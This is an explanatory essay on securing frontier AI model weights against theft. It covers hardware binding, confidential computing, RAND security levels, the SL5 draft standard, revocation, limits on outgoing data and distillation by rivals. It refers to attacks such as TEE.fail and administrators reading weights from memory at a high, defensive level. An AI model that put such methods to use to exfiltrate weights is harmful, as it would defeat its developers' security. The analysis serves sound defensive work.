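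Encryption appears at SL1, but confidential computing, which binds the weights to hardware, does not appear until SL4. This is almost the reverse of cars, where immobilisers mainly stop casual thieves. One reason for the difference is that a password and ordinary encryption already stop most amateurs from getting at weights. Another is that confidential computing on GPUs was immature in 2024. Confidential computing now slows a model so little, at least on one machine with adapted software, that a developer could reasonably adopt it well before SL4.

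The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a good next step, but they agreed much less about the top levels. Some thought the measures for SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) kept these levels for weights and added a parallel set for the techniques that developers use to improve their models. RAND's newer general guide, *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), instead helps organisations choose measures to suit their own risks. For weights, it recommends hardware-based encryption, isolated storage, guards and badges, but does not sort these measures by attacker.

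The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from leading AI developers, is drafting a standard for the top level. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes the strongest attacker as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. By comparison, the equipment for TEE.fail cost about $1,000.

The draft requires accelerators that protect the weights even when someone physically attacks the hardware. Commercial chips do not yet meet this requirement. New protections take years to design into a chip, so the Task Force wants developers who may need SL5 by 2028 or 2029 to press chipmakers for them now.

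### Four thieves

Oesch and colleagues argue that any claim of security should state the attacker's budget, including time, equipment and the number of machines captured. The access a thief starts with matters just as much, because binding protects much better against some kinds of access than others.

Someone who has only the encrypted file cannot use it, however rich they are. Ordinary encryption achieves this without special hardware, as long as the key is stored elsewhere. A capable thief will therefore look for a readable copy, perhaps one that a researcher made for an experiment. RAND lists less secure copies among 38 ways to get at weights, and binding the official copy does not protect other copies that have been forgotten.

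A stolen credential may be worth almost nothing or almost everything. A customer's password only lets the thief ask the model questions. An engineer's password might let them download the weights, and this is where binding helps most, because the download is now encrypted. An administrator's password for the key broker could give them the decryption key as well. To prevent this, Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, and suggest dividing secrets between them. In the simplest version, the key *K* is

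K = A ⊕ B,

where *A* is random and each person holds one part. Neither part alone reveals anything about *K*.

If an authorised machine has no confidential computing, someone with administrator access can read the weights from its memory, as Naskar did on a small device. With confidential computing, the administrator can start the approved software and use the model, but needs a flaw in the software or the chip to copy the weights. Leading states probably know of several such flaws at any time. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that someone might combine several permitted operations to extract data that none of them would release alone. Existing chips cannot prevent this, so the draft allows only tested and signed programs to run near the weights.

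Physical possession helps a burglar less than it helps a customer. A TEE loses its keys when the power goes off, so a stolen server has to ask the broker for the decryption key again, and the owner can tell the broker to refuse. The burglar is like a thief who has towed away a car without its key. But a customer has a running machine that the broker still approves, plenty of time, and access to cheap equipment like that used in TEE.fail. Oesch and colleagues think that some forms of binding can help even after an attacker has captured a device, but they say a device needs separate physical protection against a laboratory that can open the chip and probe its circuits.

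### Why one copy is enough

Suppose that thieves make 100 independent attempts and that each has a 1% chance of success. If each attempt is on a different car in a fleet, the average loss is

100 × 0.01 = 1 car.

If every attempt is on the same model's weights, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The fleet is just as likely to lose at least one car, but its owner still has nearly all the cars. If one copy of the weights is stolen, their owner permanently loses control of the model, because the thief can duplicate that copy without limit for the price of a hard drive.

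A hundred attempts is a realistic number. RAND's fourth class of attackers consists of groups that can run such operations more than 100 times a year, though not all against the same target. RAND's experts estimated a single operation's chance of success, and RAND warns that repeated attempts raise the overall chance.

The table shows what happens to both owners as each attempt gets less likely to succeed.

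| Chance of success per attempt | Cars lost, on average | Chance that the weights escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.6% | 0.6 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 1% |

The second row represents a defence as effective as the Dutch immobilisers, which cut thefts by about 40%. That was well worth 50 euros a car, but it would still leave a 45% chance of the weights being stolen. To reduce that chance to 1%, the owner has to make each attempt 100 times less likely to succeed.

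A single barrier will rarely achieve this, so RAND requires several independent layers of security: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. If two layers each fail 1% of the time, independently, both fail together only 0.01% of the time. Binding can be one of these layers, but supposedly separate protections often depend on each other. TEE.fail, for example, got past NVIDIA's check by defeating Intel's.

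Real attempts are not fully independent either. If all 100 relied on the same flaw, and there was a 1% chance that the flaw existed, thieves would get the weights only 1% of the time. (The fleet would still lose one car on average, because it would have a 1% chance of losing all 100.) But thieves who learn from their failures become more likely to succeed.

### Keys, revocation, locations and lists

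Giving every car its own secret limits the damage when a thief discovers one. A developer can similarly encrypt the weights with a different key for each machine, so that a key stolen from one machine does not open the file on another. But all the machines decrypt the same weights, so the risk of a leak depends more on the number of machines than on the number of keys. If each machine has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% with ten machines and 63% with 1,000.

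Giving each machine its own credentials is still worthwhile, because a thief who captures one machine cannot impersonate the rest. Oesch and colleagues also discuss hiding a different mark in each machine's copy of the weights, which could show where a leak came from. The mark would have to survive further training and comparison of several copies by thieves, and it would not stop anyone from using the model in private.

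Revocation means telling the broker to refuse a particular machine, user or version of the software. It stops later releases of the key and, if machines must renew their authorisation, also stops those already running. It cannot recall weights that someone has already extracted. Lin and colleagues copied weights from a shared graphics card at a speed that would move two terabytes in about three hours, so the owner may have very little time to act.

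A physical limit on outgoing data would give the owner much longer. For SL4, RAND suggests limiting a protected site's output to about 5% of the weights' size per year, so a complete copy would take 20 years to leave. For a two-terabyte model, the limit would be 100 gigabytes a year, or about 17 billion words. That is 17,000 words a year for each of a million customers, so a popular service would need many sites or a looser limit. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

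A broker could also refuse to release the key to a machine outside an approved area. A network address is poor evidence of location, because traffic can pass through a proxy in another country. Timing is better evidence. If a trusted server sends a challenge and receives the signed answer within one millisecond, the machine that answered is at most

300,000 km/s × 0.001 s ÷ 2 = 150 km

away. That is often enough to establish the country but not the building. It also fails if the thief has copied the machine's attestation key, because an accomplice near the server can then answer in its place. If the thief is a customer with an authorised machine at the approved address, the check achieves nothing.

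A list of approved processors can specify types of chip or individual chips. A list of types lets the owner of the weights exclude those with known flaws, but TEE.fail worked on several recent generations of Intel's server processors, so a strict list might leave few types to choose from. A list of individual chips is more useful, because the thief then has to reach a listed machine, which may be in a guarded building. Such a list gives much less protection when the customer owns the machine.

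### Cost, detection and delay

The best argument for binding is that copying a file is no longer enough to steal a model. Someone with an engineer's password also has to deceive the broker, corrupt one of its administrators or attack an authorised machine. This puts the weights out of reach of many criminals and dishonest employees. It deters leading states less, because they reuse the tools they build. RAND points out that an extra attack then costs them much less than developing the tools.

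The additional steps also give the owner more chances to notice the thief. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that a failed attempt exposes the thief and ends the campaign. A thief who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with a probability of

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d).

With *p* at 1% and *d* at 5%, the thief's chance of succeeding before being detected is about 17%. With no risk of detection, the same thief would be certain to succeed eventually. A modest chance of detection can therefore be worth more than a large reduction in *p*, provided someone reads the broker's logs and acts on them. The benefit is smaller against many separate thieves, since catching one does not stop the others.

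Delay is valuable because AI developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a thief delayed for two years could then train an equally good model with an eighth of the original computing, and would have less reason to steal the old one. Delay helps less against misuse, because a model that can help someone build a weapon stays dangerous after better models appear.

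Relying on binding alone would still be a mistake. RAND stresses that strong protection against one type of attack does not make up for weak protection against another, and the attacks it lists include bribery, extortion and tampering with suppliers' equipment. Binding also does not protect the techniques behind the model, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe as harder to contain than weights because they are also in employees' heads and can leak in conversation.

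Binding could increase the total risk of a leak if it made developers too confident. Ten machines in a guarded data centre, each with a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, give a total risk of about 1%. If the developer then trusts binding enough to put the model on 100 customers' machines that are each just as safe, the risk rises to about 10%. In practice, the customers' machines would probably be less safe.

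### Copying a model through its answers

Someone can also copy many of a model's abilities without getting its weights, through distillation, which Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines as training a second model on the outputs of the first. Developers often do this legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. Hardware binding cannot prevent a rival from doing it, because customers must be able to read the answers they pay for.

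*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accuses six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models. The three US agencies say the companies have collected billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The companies needed only customer access, which they obtained directly, through cloud providers and resellers, or through proxies that hid their location. They kept costs down by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. According to the agencies, distillation greatly reduced the time and money the companies needed to train leading models of their own.

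Distillation gives a rival less than theft would. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes a memorandum in which the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that distilled models do not match the full capabilities of the originals, although their makers can sell them more cheaply. The weights are therefore still worth stealing, but a rival that can get most of what it wants through ordinary accounts has less need to attack a chip.

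The defences are also quite different. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers look for suspicious accounts, share information about them with other companies, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. But a developer who suspects the wrong account will give an honest customer worse service.

Outsiders cannot distil a model that its developer uses only internally, because they never see its answers. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most advanced models to produce more of their value through AI research inside the companies that built them. For such a model, theft of the weights would be a much larger share of the risk, so binding would be more valuable.
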